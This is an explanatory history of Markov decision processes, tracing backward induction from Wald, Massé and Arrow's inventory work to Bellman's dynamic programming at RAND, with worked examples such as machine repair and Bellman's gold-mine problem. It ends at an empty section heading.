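# From Bellman's dynamic programming to Markov decision processes and reward-maximizing agents

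## What is a Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions, in which each choice brings an immediate gain or loss and also affects the situation for the next choice. The model dates from the 1950s, and analysts have since applied it widely in business and engineering. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Introduction* to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes* gives inventory control and telecommunications protocols as examples. MDPs are also the mathematical basis of reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. The computing society ACM (2025) gave its Turing Award to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for developing RL. It said they had built on MDPs, and cited the Go program AlphaGo and the chatbot ChatGPT as systems that RL had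 helped to produce.

The choice that earns the most today can be a bad one over a year. For example, a workshop that never services its machines saves money this week but loses money later. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this trade-off precisely enough to calculate how much later loss a present saving is worth.

### The parts of the model

For example, a workshop might have one machine, which is either good or worn. Each day the owner either runs it or repairs it. Running a good machine earns 10 units of money, but half the time the machine is worn by the next morning. Running a worn machine earns only 4, and it stays worn. A repair takes a day and costs 5, after which the machine is good again.

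| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 10 | Good or worn, each with probability 0.5 |
| Worn | Run | 4 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | −5 | Good |

The table is nearly a complete MDP. A **state** describes the situation when a decision is made, and here there are two. An **action** is a choice available in that state. A **transition probability** is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The **reward** is the number attached to each step, and costs are counted as negative rewards.

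A decision process is "Markov", after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, if the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on RL, treats this as a restriction on the state and not on the decision process. The modeler therefore has to include in the state everything about the past that matters for the future. If a machine wore out more often three weeks after a repair than just after one, the state "good" would be too coarse, and the owner would have to split it by time since the last repair.

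QuantEcon's *Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter for economists, describes a real version of this problem from John Rust's 1987 study of a bus workshop, whose superintendent had to decide when to replace engines. In the chapter's simplified version, the state can be the mileage, which increases randomly and resets to zero when the engine is replaced. The structure is the same as in the workshop above, but with more than two levels of wear.

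A **policy** is a rule that gives an action for each state. It may instead give a probability for each action, as when a coin toss decides whether to repair a worn machine. The workshop's only real choice is whether to repair a worn machine, so its only two policies without randomness are to always repair it or never repair it.

To compare the two policies, the owner needs a way to add up rewards over time. The **horizon** is how far ahead rewards count. Some problems have a fixed last step. Others break into separate runs that each start fresh, like games of chess, which RL researchers call **episodes**. The machine has no last day, so a plain sum of its earnings would grow without limit under either policy. The usual remedy is a **discount factor**, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if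 it comes one day later and 8.1 if it comes two days later. Discounting keeps the total finite. A reward of 1 every day forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

### The Bellman equation

The **value function** of a policy gives, for each state, the total discounted reward to expect from that state onward under that policy. Adding up an endless series for every state looks laborious, but there is a shortcut. Write the rewards to come as R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on. Their discounted total is

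R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … = R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + …)

and the bracket on the right is simply the same total seen from one step later. The value of a state therefore equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next. This is the **Bellman equation**, after the American mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s is the present state and V(s) is its value. The policy prescribes action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking that action. The symbol s′ ("s prime") is a possible next state, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching it. The sign Σ means adding up over all possible next states, so the sum is their average value, weighted by how likely each one is.

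Each state has one such equation, so a problem with two states gives two equations in two unknowns. A second version, the Bellman optimality equation, describes the best that any policy can do. It has the same right-hand side, except that a is whichever action makes that side largest. QuantEcon describes this approach as reducing an infinitely long problem to one with two periods, the present and everything after it. **Dynamic programming** is the general name for solving a many-stage decision problem by relating the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it.

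### Should the owner repair?

Let G be the value of a good machine and W the value of a worn one, with γ = 0.9. If the owner always repairs a worn machine, the two Bellman equations are

G = 10 + 0.9(0.5G + 0.5W)

W = −5 + 0.9G

Substituting the second equation into the first gives G = 10 + 0.45G + 0.45(−5 + 0.9G), which simplifies to G = 7.75 + 0.855G. So G = 7.75/0.145, or about 53.4, and W = −5 + 0.9 × 53.4, or about 43.1.

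If the owner never repairs, a worn machine earns 4 a day forever:

W = 4 + 0.9W, so W = 4/0.1 = 40

G = 10 + 0.45G + 0.45 × 40 = 28 + 0.45G, so G = 28/0.55, or about 50.9

Repairing does better from both starting states, 53.4 against 50.9 and 43.1 against 40. If it did better from only one, the comparison would not settle which policy is best. In a finite MDP with discounting, some policy is always at least as good as every other from every state, and Murphy (2024), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, adds that at least one such policy involves no randomness. The workshop has only two policies without randomness, so repairing is optimal.

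No other scheme, such as running the worn machine for a few days before repairing it, does better than the repair policy. Repairing a worn machine is worth 43.1, while running it for one more day and then returning to the policy is worth 4 + 0.9 × 43.1, or about 42.8. A single departure from the policy therefore loses money, and because the optimality equation has only one solution, longer or more complicated departures cannot improve on the policy either.

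Repairing the worn machine is better than running it by only about 0.3. Repairing leaves the owner 9 worse off today, paying 5 instead of earning 4, but provides a good machine tomorrow, which is worth about 10.3 more than a worn one, or 9.3 after a day's discount. Running the machine would be better if the repair cost 6 instead of 5, or if γ were somewhat smaller.

### Two methods of calculation

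With two states and two policies one can work out everything by hand. Larger problems need a procedure, and there are two standard ones.

**Value iteration** starts with a guess, usually zero for every state, puts it into the right-hand side of the optimality equation to get a better guess, and repeats. For the workshop, each sweep carries the larger of the two "worn" figures into the next. The first five sweeps are as follows.

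| Sweep | Good | Worn, if run | Worn, if repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 4.00 | −5.00 |
| 2 | 16.30 | 7.60 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 20.76 | 10.84 | 9.67 |
| 4 | 24.22 | 13.76 | 13.68 |
| 5 | 27.09 | 16.38 | 16.80 |

The figures in sweep 4 are the best totals available to an owner who will close the workshop after four more days. That owner should leave a worn machine alone. With five or more days left, repairing it is better, though only slightly at five. **Backward induction** works out the last decision first, then each earlier one based on what follows. Value iteration is backward induction continued until the numbers stop changing. The right decision appears at the fifth sweep, but the values take nearly sixty sweeps to come within 0.1 of 53.4 and 43.1.

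**Policy iteration**, which Ronald Howard introduced, works on whole policies. If the first policy is "never repair", solving its equations exactly gives values of 50.9 and 40. The next step is to check whether changing any single action would improve on those values. Repairing a worn machine would be worth −5 + 0.9 × 50.9, or about 40.8, which is more than 40, so the new policy repairs worn machines. Solving its equations gives 53.4 and 43.1. No further change looks better, so the procedure stops after two rounds. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if an action is better when taken once, with the old policy followed afterward, then adopting it permanently also improves the policy. Because a finite problem has finitely many policies, the improvements must eventually stop, and they do so at an optimal policy. Each round requires an exact solution of all the equations,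 which takes a lot of computation when there are many states.

### When nobody knows the table

Both methods start from the complete table of probabilities and rewards, which the program in RL usually lacks. Suppose the program controlling the workshop's machine hasn't been given the probability that a good machine wears out, which is one half, or the effects of a repair. It can still try actions and record, for each action in each state, the discounted total of the rewards that followed. One simple approach is to average these totals over many occasions. Sutton and Barto point out that for a fixed policy such averages approach the true values as the number of occasions grows. The program can then favor the action with the higher average, but it must sometimes take the other one, because an early run of bad luck may have made the better action look worse. Later learning rules are much more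 efficient, but they too use experience in place of known probabilities.

A second reason to learn from experience is that a problem may have too many states to sweep through, even when the table is available in principle. Backgammon has clear rules but, by Sutton and Barto's count, about 10²⁰ states. At a million states per second, one sweep of value iteration would take about three million years. A learning program can concentrate on the positions that come up in play. Sutton and Barto present nearly all RL methods as attempts to get the effect of dynamic programming with less computation and without a perfect model.

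### A plan for a machine, or an agent that wants reward

Nothing so far has depended on who or what is making the decisions. There are two quite different ways to fill that gap.

In the older one, an analyst plans on behalf of somebody with an interest in the outcome. In Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), "we" observe the state of a system once a day and choose an action, after which "we receive an immediate income" and the system moves to a new state. This "we" is outside the system. In the workshop example, the rewards are therefore entries in the owner's accounts, and the machine has no goal. The calculation produces a maintenance rule, "repair when worn", which an employee could follow without knowing about discounting or the cost of a repair.

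In the newer reading, the decision-maker is part of the model. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each step the agent receives a state and a reward from the environment and sends back an action. Sutton and Barto write elsewhere in the book that "the agent's sole objective is to maximize the total reward it receives", and they compare reward to pleasure and pain in a biological system. In the workshop example, the agent is now the program that controls the machine, and the 10, the 4 and the −5 are signals it receives. It repairs the worn machine because this earns it more reward in the long run.

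The calculation is identical in both cases, including the 53.4 and the 43.1. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares the vocabularies of control engineering and RL, and much of the difference is a minus sign. Control engineers choose a controller that minimizes total cost, while RL researchers choose a policy that maximizes total reward, which is the negative of cost. In a footnote to their chapter on MDPs, Sutton and Barto explain that they prefer "agent" and "environment" to the engineers' "controller" and "plant" because a wider audience will understand them.

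The second reading differs from the first in more than wording. A planner can work out the policy in advance, and the finished policy makes no reference to reward. A program that learns by trial and error needs to receive reward as a signal while it acts, because that signal changes its behavior. To say that the program also *wants* the signal, in any sense beyond choosing actions that increase it, is a further claim, and nothing in the Bellman equation expresses it. Nobody could make that claim until the planner's model included an agent. What follows explains how that happened and what the agent reading assumes about time, reward, state and the line between the agent and everything else.

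## Who solved sequential decisions backwards before Bellman?

A workshop owner can work out when to repair a worn machine by reasoning backwards from the last day. Statisticians, engineers and economists reasoned this way in the 1940s, before Bellman turned it into a general method. Most of them worked for clients who were fighting a war or preparing for one. The French and American work developed separately.

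### Captain Schuyler's objection

In 1942 the US government set up a Statistical Research Group at Columbia University to work on military problems. W. Allen Wallis was its director of research, and its members included the economist Milton Friedman and the statisticians Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reproduces Friedman's account of one problem. The Navy had two designs for a projectile, A and B, and fired them in pairs to learn which was better. The standard advice was to fix the number of firings in advance, say at 1,000. The Navy would judge A better if it won more than 53% of them, B better if A won fewer than 47%, and neither better if the result fell in between.

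A Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, objected that this was wasteful, because an experienced ordnance officer might see after a few hundred rounds that one design was far better and would stop there. In *A Review of Sequential Analysis*, Wojton, Medlin and colleagues (2020) describe a test of anti-aircraft fire at a dive bomber instead of a comparison of two projectiles. In both versions, Schuyler wanted a rule, written beforehand, for ending a trial early.

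Wallis and Friedman saw that the standard test could be improved by stopping early. Once A has won 531 rounds, the rest of the 1,000 cannot change the verdict. A test designed to end early might save many more rounds. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's recollection that Friedman thought the idea might be bigger than any the two of them would have again. Wallis doubted that their mathematics was good enough, and they took the idea to Wald, knowing that they might get little credit for it. Wald was unenthusiastic. The next day he telephoned to say that the idea was logical, but that such tests would probably be less powerful than the existing ones. On the second day he called again to say that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them.

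As Wojton and colleagues mention, Dodge and Romig anticipated the idea in 1929, when they proposed inspecting a small sample from a batch of goods and taking a larger one only in borderline cases. Wald's test allows a decision after every observation. The National Defense Research Committee kept it secret for a time before Wald (1945) published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

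### The sequential probability ratio test

Suppose that a gun hits its target with a probability of either 0.5 or 0.7, and the Navy wants to know which. It first chooses two error rates. The chance of concluding 0.7 when the truth is 0.5 is α (alpha), and the chance of concluding 0.5 when the truth is 0.7 is β (beta). After each round the statistician works out a ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the hit rate is 0.7, divided by their probability if it is 0.5. There are then three possibilities:

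- If the ratio has risen to (1 − β)/α or more, stop and conclude 0.7.
- If it has fallen to β/(1 − α) or less, stop and conclude 0.5.
- Otherwise, fire another round.

With both error rates at 5%, the upper limit is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the lower limit is 1/19, or about 0.053. The ratio starts at 1. Each hit multiplies it by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each miss by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Eight straight hits bring it to only 14.8, but a ninth brings it to 20.7, and the test ends in favor of 0.7. Six straight misses bring it down to 0.047, and the test ends in favor of 0.5. Mixed results take longer, since one miss cancels about one and a half hits.

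Any series of results that ends the test at an upper limit A is at least A times as probable under 0.7 as under 0.5. Summed over all such series, the chance of rightly concluding 0.7, which is 1 − β, must be at least A times the chance of wrongly concluding it, which is α. So A can be at most (1 − β)/α. The same reasoning gives the lower limit. Both limits are approximate because the last round usually carries the ratio past the limit, as the ninth hit did. The resulting error is small. With limits of 19 and 1/19, neither true error rate can exceed 1/19, or about 5.3%.

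By Wald's approximate formula, which ignores the overshoot, this test takes about 30 rounds on average if the true rate is 0.5 and 32 if it is 0.7. A test with a fixed number of rounds needs between 60 and 70 for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

### What is one more round worth?

The ratio test takes the error rates as given, so it can't show whether 5% is the right figure. That surely depends on the price of a shell and the harm done by adopting the wrong gun. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, included both. The theory separates the "terminal" decision, such as accepting or rejecting a batch of goods, from decisions about how to continue the experiment. It assigns a loss to wrong terminal decisions and a cost to experimentation. If the statistician can also assign probabilities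 to the possible truths at the start, the best plan has the smallest expected total of loss and cost. Wald called this a Bayes solution. For a statistician without such probabilities, he offered the plan whose worst case is least bad.

In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1949), Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick studied the choice between stopping to act and paying for another observation. They first capped the number of observations, which gave them a last stage to work back from, and then let the cap grow. This method is backward induction, and a cap of two observations is enough to illustrate it.

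Suppose that the gun's hit rate is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.5, that a wrong conclusion about it means a loss of 100, and that each round fired adds a loss of 1. Backward induction starts with the decision whether to fire a second round. If the first round was a hit, the probability that the rate is 0.7 is 0.35/0.60, or 0.583, so stopping there and concluding 0.7 has an expected loss of 41.7. Firing again would lead to a conclusion of 0.7 after a hit or 0.5 after a miss. The probability that the rate is 0.5 but the second round hits is 0.417 × 0.5 = 0.208, and the probability that the rate is 0.7 but the second round misses is 0.583 × 0.3 = 0.175. The expected loss from these two errors is 38.3, or 39.3 including the second round.

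| First round | Probability that the rate is 0.7 | Expected loss if stopping | Expected loss if firing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 0.583 | 41.7 | 39.3 |
| Miss | 0.375 | 37.5 | 38.5 |

So the Navy should fire again after a hit and stop after a miss. After a miss, 0.5 would still be the likelier rate even if the second round hit, so firing it could not change the verdict and would waste a shell.

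The calculation then moves back to the first round, which hits with probability 0.6. Firing it gives an expected loss of 1 + 0.6 × 39.3 + 0.4 × 37.5, or 39.6, including the cost of the round. Giving a verdict without firing has an expected loss of 50, so the first round is worth firing. If a round cost 4 instead of 1, the first would still be worth firing, but a second never would.

With no cap on the number of rounds, the same comparison becomes an equation. Write q for the current probability that the rate is 0.7, and J(q) for the smallest expected loss from that point on:

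J(q) = the smallest of 100q, 100(1 − q) and 1 + E[J(q′)]

The first two terms are the expected losses from concluding 0.5 and 0.7. The third is the cost of another round plus the expected loss from the new probability q′, where E means expected value. This is the Bellman optimality equation, with losses in place of rewards. Wald and Wolfowitz gave recursion formulas of this kind in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (1950). Coleman shows that the best rule has two cutoffs and continues only while q lies between them. This is Wald's ratio test again, because the ratio and q carry the same information. When the two rates start out equally likely, a ratio of 19 corresponds to a q of 0.95. The costs now determine the cutoffs.

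### Water or coal

Pierre Massé was an engineer who built and ran hydroelectric works in the Pyrenees for a French electricity network, the Union d'Électricité. Klein (2007), in *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization*, describes the problem Massé faced after France went to war in September 1939. Coal was very scarce. Releasing water from a reservoir saved coal that month, but keeping it back could save coal later, when the need might be greater. Each month the managers had to decide how much water to release without knowing how much rain and snowmelt would arrive or how much electricity people would want.

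The end of summer was the hardest time. In three years out of four the autumn was wet, and a full reservoir would overflow, losing the saved water. In the other years the autumn was dry, and an empty reservoir meant a shortage. Suppose a unit of water saves one ton of coal if released now and is worth nothing in a wet autumn. Then it is worth keeping only if in a dry autumn it would save more than four tons, or prevent a shortage as bad as losing four tons.

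Massé's rule generalizes this comparison. Let U(q) be the value of releasing an amount q this month, and S(Y) the expected future value of the amount Y left behind. The manager should choose q to make U(q) + S(Y) as large as possible. Since every unit released is a unit not kept, the best point is where one more unit has the same value either way:

u(q) = s(Y)

Here u is the value of releasing one extra unit of water through the turbines, and s is the value of keeping it in the reservoir. If u is greater than s, the manager should release more, unless the reservoir is already empty.

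The value of water held in reserve is hard to know because it depends on all later decisions. Massé found it by assuming a value for the reserve at a distant date and working back month by month. The further back the calculation goes, the less that assumption matters, just as the starting guess matters less with each step of value iteration. Klein counts Blaise Pascal's recursive methods among Massé's tools. In 1654 Pascal had used one to divide the stakes of an interrupted game. Two players have put in 32 coins each, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. After the next round, a player leading by two rounds to one will have either 64 coins or a level game worth 32, so the position is worth 48. A player leading two to nil will have either 64 coins or the position worth 48, so that lead is worth 56. Unlike Pascal's players, Massé's manager has a choice to make every month and must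 assume that later choices will also be good.

In 1940 Massé formulated a method for solving sequential decisions backwards, which he sketched in a hydrological yearbook published in 1943. The full account, *Application des probabilités en chaîne à l'hydrologie statistique* (Massé, 1944), followed a presentation to the statistical society of Paris. It used no discount factor and measured everything by the energy in the coal saved.

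### The Navy's stockrooms

A warehouse is like a reservoir, except that its manager controls what comes in, while what goes out depends on customers. By the early 1950s the US Navy kept records on more than three million kinds of item, according to Klein, and wanted to be ready for war without buying more stock than it needed. In the summer of 1950 the Office of Naval Research brought a small group to a logistics conference at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research institute in California. *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951) came out of that meeting.

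They started from a rule that many storekeepers already used. When stock falls to a level s or below, order enough to bring it up to a higher level S. Otherwise order nothing. Demand in each period is random, with known probabilities. Every order costs a fixed amount K, storing one unit for one period costs c, and running out costs a penalty A. Under such a rule the level of stock is, in their word, "Markovian". If y is the present stock, l(y) the expected cost of the coming period and L(y) the total discounted cost from now on, then

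L(y) = l(y) + γE[L(y′)]

where γ is the discount factor and y′ the stock at the start of the next period. This has the same form as the equations for a workshop that always repairs. It gives the cost of following one particular rule, and Arrow and colleagues then looked for the S and s that made this cost smallest.

That search generally requires numerical methods, but they solved one case by formula, with no discounting and with exponentially distributed demand, in which small demands are common and large ones increasingly rare. If stock is measured in units of average demand per period, the long-run average cost is lowest when the gap between S and s is √(2K/c) and s is ln[(A/c) / (1 + gap)]. With K = 8, c = 1 and A = 100, the gap is 4 and s is ln 20, or about 3. The storekeeper should reorder when stock falls to about three periods' average demand, and fill up to about seven. A higher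 penalty for running out raises both levels, while a higher charge per order widens the gap between them.

Arrow and colleagues took the form of the rule from practice and did not show that it was the best. Klein credits the economist Herbert Scarf with proving in 1960 that, under certain assumptions about costs, no other rule does better. Arrow and colleagues also raised the case of a storekeeper who does not know the probabilities of demand and must revise the orders as evidence comes in. They left it unsolved and referred readers to Wald and to the 1949 paper on sequential decisions.

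### How close did they come?

| | Sequential testing | Massé | Arrow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | US Navy | French electricity network | US Navy |
| State | Probability of each hit rate, given the results so far | Water in the reservoir and time of year | Stock on hand |
| Choice | Stop or fire again | How much water to release | When and how much to order |
| Uncertainty | Result of the next round | Inflow and demand for power | Demand for the item |
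| Cost | Wrong verdicts and rounds fired | Coal burned and shortages | Orders, storage and shortages |

Each column contains the parts of a Markov decision process, and the analysts all used some form of value function, but each method also relied on a particular feature of its problem. In sequential testing, firing another round changes what the Navy knows but not the gun, so there is no action like repair that changes the gun itself. Massé's comparison of one unit more or less works for water, which a manager can release in any amount, but not for choosing between running a machine and repairing it. Arrow and colleagues compared rules of one fixed form, whereas a general method would find the best action in every state without assuming the rule's form.

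In all of this work the decision-maker stood outside the model, as in the older reading of the workshop example.

Arrow, Harris and Marschak had not read Massé when they wrote their paper, and they added a footnote regretting it. The economists met Massé, an engineer, only later, at conferences in Paris. In a 1957 address that Klein reproduces, Arrow named Massé's and Wald's work as sources of the common principle and said Bellman was the first to see how general it was.

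## What was Bellman working on at RAND?

In the summer of 1951, Richard Bellman was studying how bombers should divide a few atomic bombs between targets when a bomber could be lost on any raid. He published it as a problem about two gold mines and a fragile machine. Working on this and similar problems, he developed a general method for the kind of decision that Massé and Wald had each solved in a particular case.

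### A planning contract

In March 1946 the Army Air Forces, soon to become the US Air Force, hired the Douglas Aircraft Company to recommend techniques and equipment for intercontinental war. *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing* (Klein, 2007) reports that a Douglas vice president described this as a contract for planning rather than research or production. In 1948 the project became the RAND Corporation, an independent nonprofit that still got most of its money from the Air Force.

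Atomic bombs were scarce and had no market price, so planners needed another way to decide where to use them. In 1950 Ed Paxson, who worked on RAND's studies of strategic bombing, asked which bombs and aircraft would do the most damage in a first strike, given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed budget for four years. By then his group had calculated expected results for more than 400,000 configurations of bombers. The Air Force criticized this approach, and in 1951 RAND turned to campaigns of several strikes, for which planners had to account for how each raid would affect the choices left for the next.

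In 1949 Bellman was a tenured associate professor at Stanford with an interest in number theory, spending a second summer as a consultant at RAND. In a passage from his autobiography reprinted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, he asks Paxson what RAND is interested in, and Paxson suggests multistage decision processes. Bellman later left Stanford for a permanent post at RAND, in 1952 according to Klein and in 1953 according to INFORMS's *Richard Bellman at RAND*. He wrote more than 300 RAND documents.

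### The name

"Programming" meant planning. The armed forces called a plan of action a program, while people who wrote instructions for computers called their work "coding". At RAND in 1948, Bellman met George Dantzig, whose linear programming was a method for dividing limited resources among activities. As late as 1955, Bellman's *Some Aspects of the Theory of Dynamic Programming* treated "planning", "scheduling" and "programming" as equivalent terms.

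Bellman recalled that he chose the name "dynamic programming" in the fall of 1950 to hide that he was doing mathematics. He did not want to alarm the Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, who had "a pathological fear and hatred of the word, research". He chose "programming" after rejecting "planning". He did not say why he rejected it, but Klein notes that Americans associated government planning with fascism and communism. He added "dynamic" because it suggested many stages and change over time, and because he thought nobody could use it as an insult.

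Bellman cannot have chosen the name "dynamic programming" to protect his work from Wilson as Secretary of Defense, because he used it before Wilson took office. *On the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, his first public paper on the subject, went to the National Academy of Sciences in June 1952. According to the US Department of Defense's *Charles E. Wilson*, Wilson took office on January 28, 1953, and was still running General Motors when President Eisenhower chose him. Bellman may have chosen the name later than the fall of 1950, because a RAND memorandum he wrote in 1951 has "sequential analysis" in its title, and Klein describes the method as still unnamed then.

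The name also did little to hide the mathematics. In the year Wilson took office, RAND issued a report by Bellman (1953), *An Introduction to the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, whose summary defines the subject as "a mathematical theory". Bellman told the story some thirty years later, and he may have dated a real worry about Wilson too early.

### The principle of optimality

In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) describes a system in which a decision at each stage changes the state. The aim is to maximize some function of the final state. His principle of optimality is that, whatever the first state and first decision, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the resulting state.

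If a plan makes a good first decision but then does less well than it could from the state it has reached, replacing the rest of the plan with the best continuation would improve the whole. The original plan was therefore not optimal.

The equation follows from this. Write p for the present state, T(p, k) for the state that decision k turns it into, and f(p, N) for the best result available with N decisions left. Once the planner has chosen k, there are N − 1 decisions left and the state is T(p, k). By the principle, the best result from there is f(T(p, k), N − 1). The planner only has to find the k that makes this largest:

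f(p, N) = the largest, over all k, of f(T(p, k), N − 1)

Mathematicians call this a functional equation because the unknown, f, is a function, not a number. If chance affects the next state, the planner averages f over the possible next states. If each stage also brings a payment, the planner adds it, and the result is the Bellman optimality equation from the workshop example. There, the owner could decide what to do with five days left by using the value of a good machine with four days left, without working out again how to earn that value.

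The stages need not be moments in time. In the 1955 paper, Bellman divides a number into parts so that their product is as large as possible, and he treats this as a series of choices of one part each. If 12 is divided into three parts and the first is x, the other two must add up to 12 − x. The largest product of two parts that add up to a is a²/4, from two equal halves, so the problem is to choose x to make x(12 − x)²/4 as large as possible. The answer is x = 4, which gives a product of 64.

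Bellman thought a good principle should guide the intuition, and he did not present the principle of optimality as a theorem. When his colleague Oliver Gross objected that it was not rigorous, Bellman replied, "Of course not. It's not even precise." The argument about replacing the rest of a plan does, however, depend on the state being Markov.

### A rule instead of a schedule

The classical approach was to compare all possible schedules and pick the best. With two choices a day for twenty days, there are 2²⁰ schedules, or about a million. Bellman blamed this on "a demand for too much information". A manager only needs to know what to do in today's state and can leave tomorrow's decision until tomorrow.

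A fixed schedule is also a bad plan when chance is involved. A workshop owner who decides in advance to repair the machine on the eighth day will waste a day and 5 units of money if the machine is still good. The owner could instead write an instruction for every possible history of good and worn mornings, but by the twentieth morning there are up to a million of these histories too. A policy needs only one instruction for each day, saying what to do if the machine is worn. If the workshop has no last day, the same instruction works for every day.

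Bellman later illustrated the difference with the pursuit of a rabbit, in a picture that Klein reproduces. A mathematician trained in the calculus of variations, the classical theory of finding the best curve, calculates the whole path of the chase beforehand. Bellman's pursuer looks up at intervals and turns toward wherever the rabbit is now. The two methods agree if the rabbit keeps to a straight line at a known speed, but if it swerves, the precalculated path is wrong and only Bellman's pursuer can correct course.

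Engineers call this kind of correction feedback control. Bellman had developed dynamic programming for decisions affected by chance, and admitted that he should have seen its use in control engineering several years earlier.

### The curse of dimensionality

A policy is short, but calculating it can take a lot of work. To divide 12 into three parts with the largest product, the planner first needs the best product of two parts for every sum that might be left over, even though the solution uses only the sum of 8. In general, the planner needs a value for every state the process might reach.

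This is easy with one state variable. A storekeeper who distinguishes 100 stock levels for each item has 100 states with one item, 10,000 with two, and 10²⁰ with ten. In 1957 Bellman called this growth the "curse of dimensionality", where each state variable is a dimension.

Dynamic programming therefore keeps the work from growing exponentially with the number of days, but not with the number of state variables. Doubling the days doubles the work, whereas comparing schedules would square it. Doubling the state variables still squares the number of states. A storekeeper can avoid this growth by treating each item separately, but only if the items do not compete for the same money or space.

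### Two gold mines

The owner of two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, has one delicate machine. Each time the owner uses it in a mine, the machine either brings up a fixed share of the gold there or breaks down for good and brings up nothing. The owner keeps choosing between the mines until the machine breaks. Which mine should the owner choose first to get the most gold on average?

| | Anaconda | Bonanza |
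|---|---|---|
| Gold in the mine | x = 100 | y = 120 |
| Chance that the machine survives one use | p = 0.9 | q = 0.6 |
| Share of the gold mined if it survives | r = 0.2 | s = 0.5 |
| Expected gain from the next use | prx = 18 | qsy = 36 |

Bonanza offers twice the immediate gain but is much harder on the machine. Write f(x, y) for the expected total under the best policy. By the principle of optimality,

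f(x, y) = the larger of p[rx + f((1 − r)x, y)] and q[sy + f(x, (1 − s)y)]

The first expression is the value of starting with Anaconda. With probability p, the owner gains rx and continues with less gold in that mine. The second expression is the corresponding value of starting with Bonanza.

There is generally no simple formula for f, but there is a simple rule for the choice. To find it, compare using Anaconda and then Bonanza with using them in the opposite order. Either way, the machine survives both uses with probability pq and leaves the same amounts in the ground, so everything after the second use is equal and cancels out. What remains is

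Anaconda first: prx + p × qsy = 18 + 0.9 × 36 = 50.4

Bonanza first: qsy + q × prx = 36 + 0.6 × 18 = 46.8

Anaconda should come first when prx + p × qsy is greater than qsy + q × prx. Rearranging gives the condition

prx/(1 − p) > qsy/(1 − q)

Each side is the expected gain from using the machine once, divided by the chance of losing it. The ratio is 18/0.1 = 180 for Anaconda and 36/0.4 = 90 for Bonanza, so the owner should start with Anaconda.

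Bellman and Lehman (1953), in *A Functional Equation in the Theory of Dynamic Programming and Its Generalizations*, give this rule and complete the proof, since comparing the two orders does not by itself rule out using one mine several times in a row. They begin with positions where Bonanza is almost empty and Anaconda is plainly the better choice. They then consider positions with slightly more gold in Bonanza, where using Bonanza once would lead back to the first group. Starting with Bonanza would then mean using Anaconda next, but using Anaconda first and Bonanza second is better, so Anaconda is again the better choice. They repeat this step until they reach the line where the two ratios are equal.

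The denominators need care, because Bellman printed them in 1954 as 1 − r and 1 − s. The printer was not to blame, since Bellman's RAND typescript has the same slip and the 1955 paper repeats it. With those denominators the figures would be 22.5 for Anaconda and 72 for Bonanza, and the owner would start with the wrong mine.

As long as the machine keeps working, the correct rule is to use it at Anaconda four times, until the ratio there has fallen from 180 to about 74. It then goes to Bonanza once, back to Anaconda three times, and so on. This mines about 86 units on average. Always choosing the larger immediate gain would mine about 73 at best.

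Bellman recalled being intrigued that the solution came most easily as an action rather than as a formula for the unknown function. A rule for choosing actions was also more useful to the Air Force, which cared more about what to do than about the exact value of the result. In the 1954 address he also proposed starting the calculation from a guessed policy, so that each round gives values at least as high as the last.

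The rule extends to any number of mines, as long as each use of the machine affects only one of them. An owner with ten mines can compare ten ratios instead of building a table of 10²⁰ states. Few problems have such a simple rule, and Bellman cited a counterexample by Samuel Karlin and Harold Shapiro to show that this one fails in more complicated processes. The rule also fails if the owner can use the machine only once more. Bonanza is then the better choice, because there is no later mining to save the machine for.

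A different aim can change what the state has to include. Suppose the owner only wants to mine at least 45 units in total, and 64 are left in Anaconda and 120 in Bonanza. If the machine has already brought up 36, one more success at Anaconda is enough, and the chance of that is 90%. If it has brought up nothing, Anaconda would take six successes in a row, a chance of about 53%, so Bonanza is better, with a chance of 60%. The best choice differs even though the same amount of gold is left in each mine. For such aims, Bellman and Lehman add the amount already mined to the state.

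Klein traces the gold mines to a RAND study of repeated atomic attacks that Edward Quade directed in the summer of 1951. The machine stands for a bomber carrying an atomic bomb, the mines for two targets, the gold for the damage done to them, and a breakdown for the loss of the bomber to enemy fire. The assumption that a broken machine brings up nothing also comes from the study, which gave no credit for a bomb that fell short of its target. The equation counts the loss of the machine only as gold it can no longer mine, so the military version gives no weight to the crew's deaths in themselves. Klein notes that the Air Force criticized RAND's calculations for leaving out servicemen's lives or putting a price on them.

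### Bellman's list of assumptions

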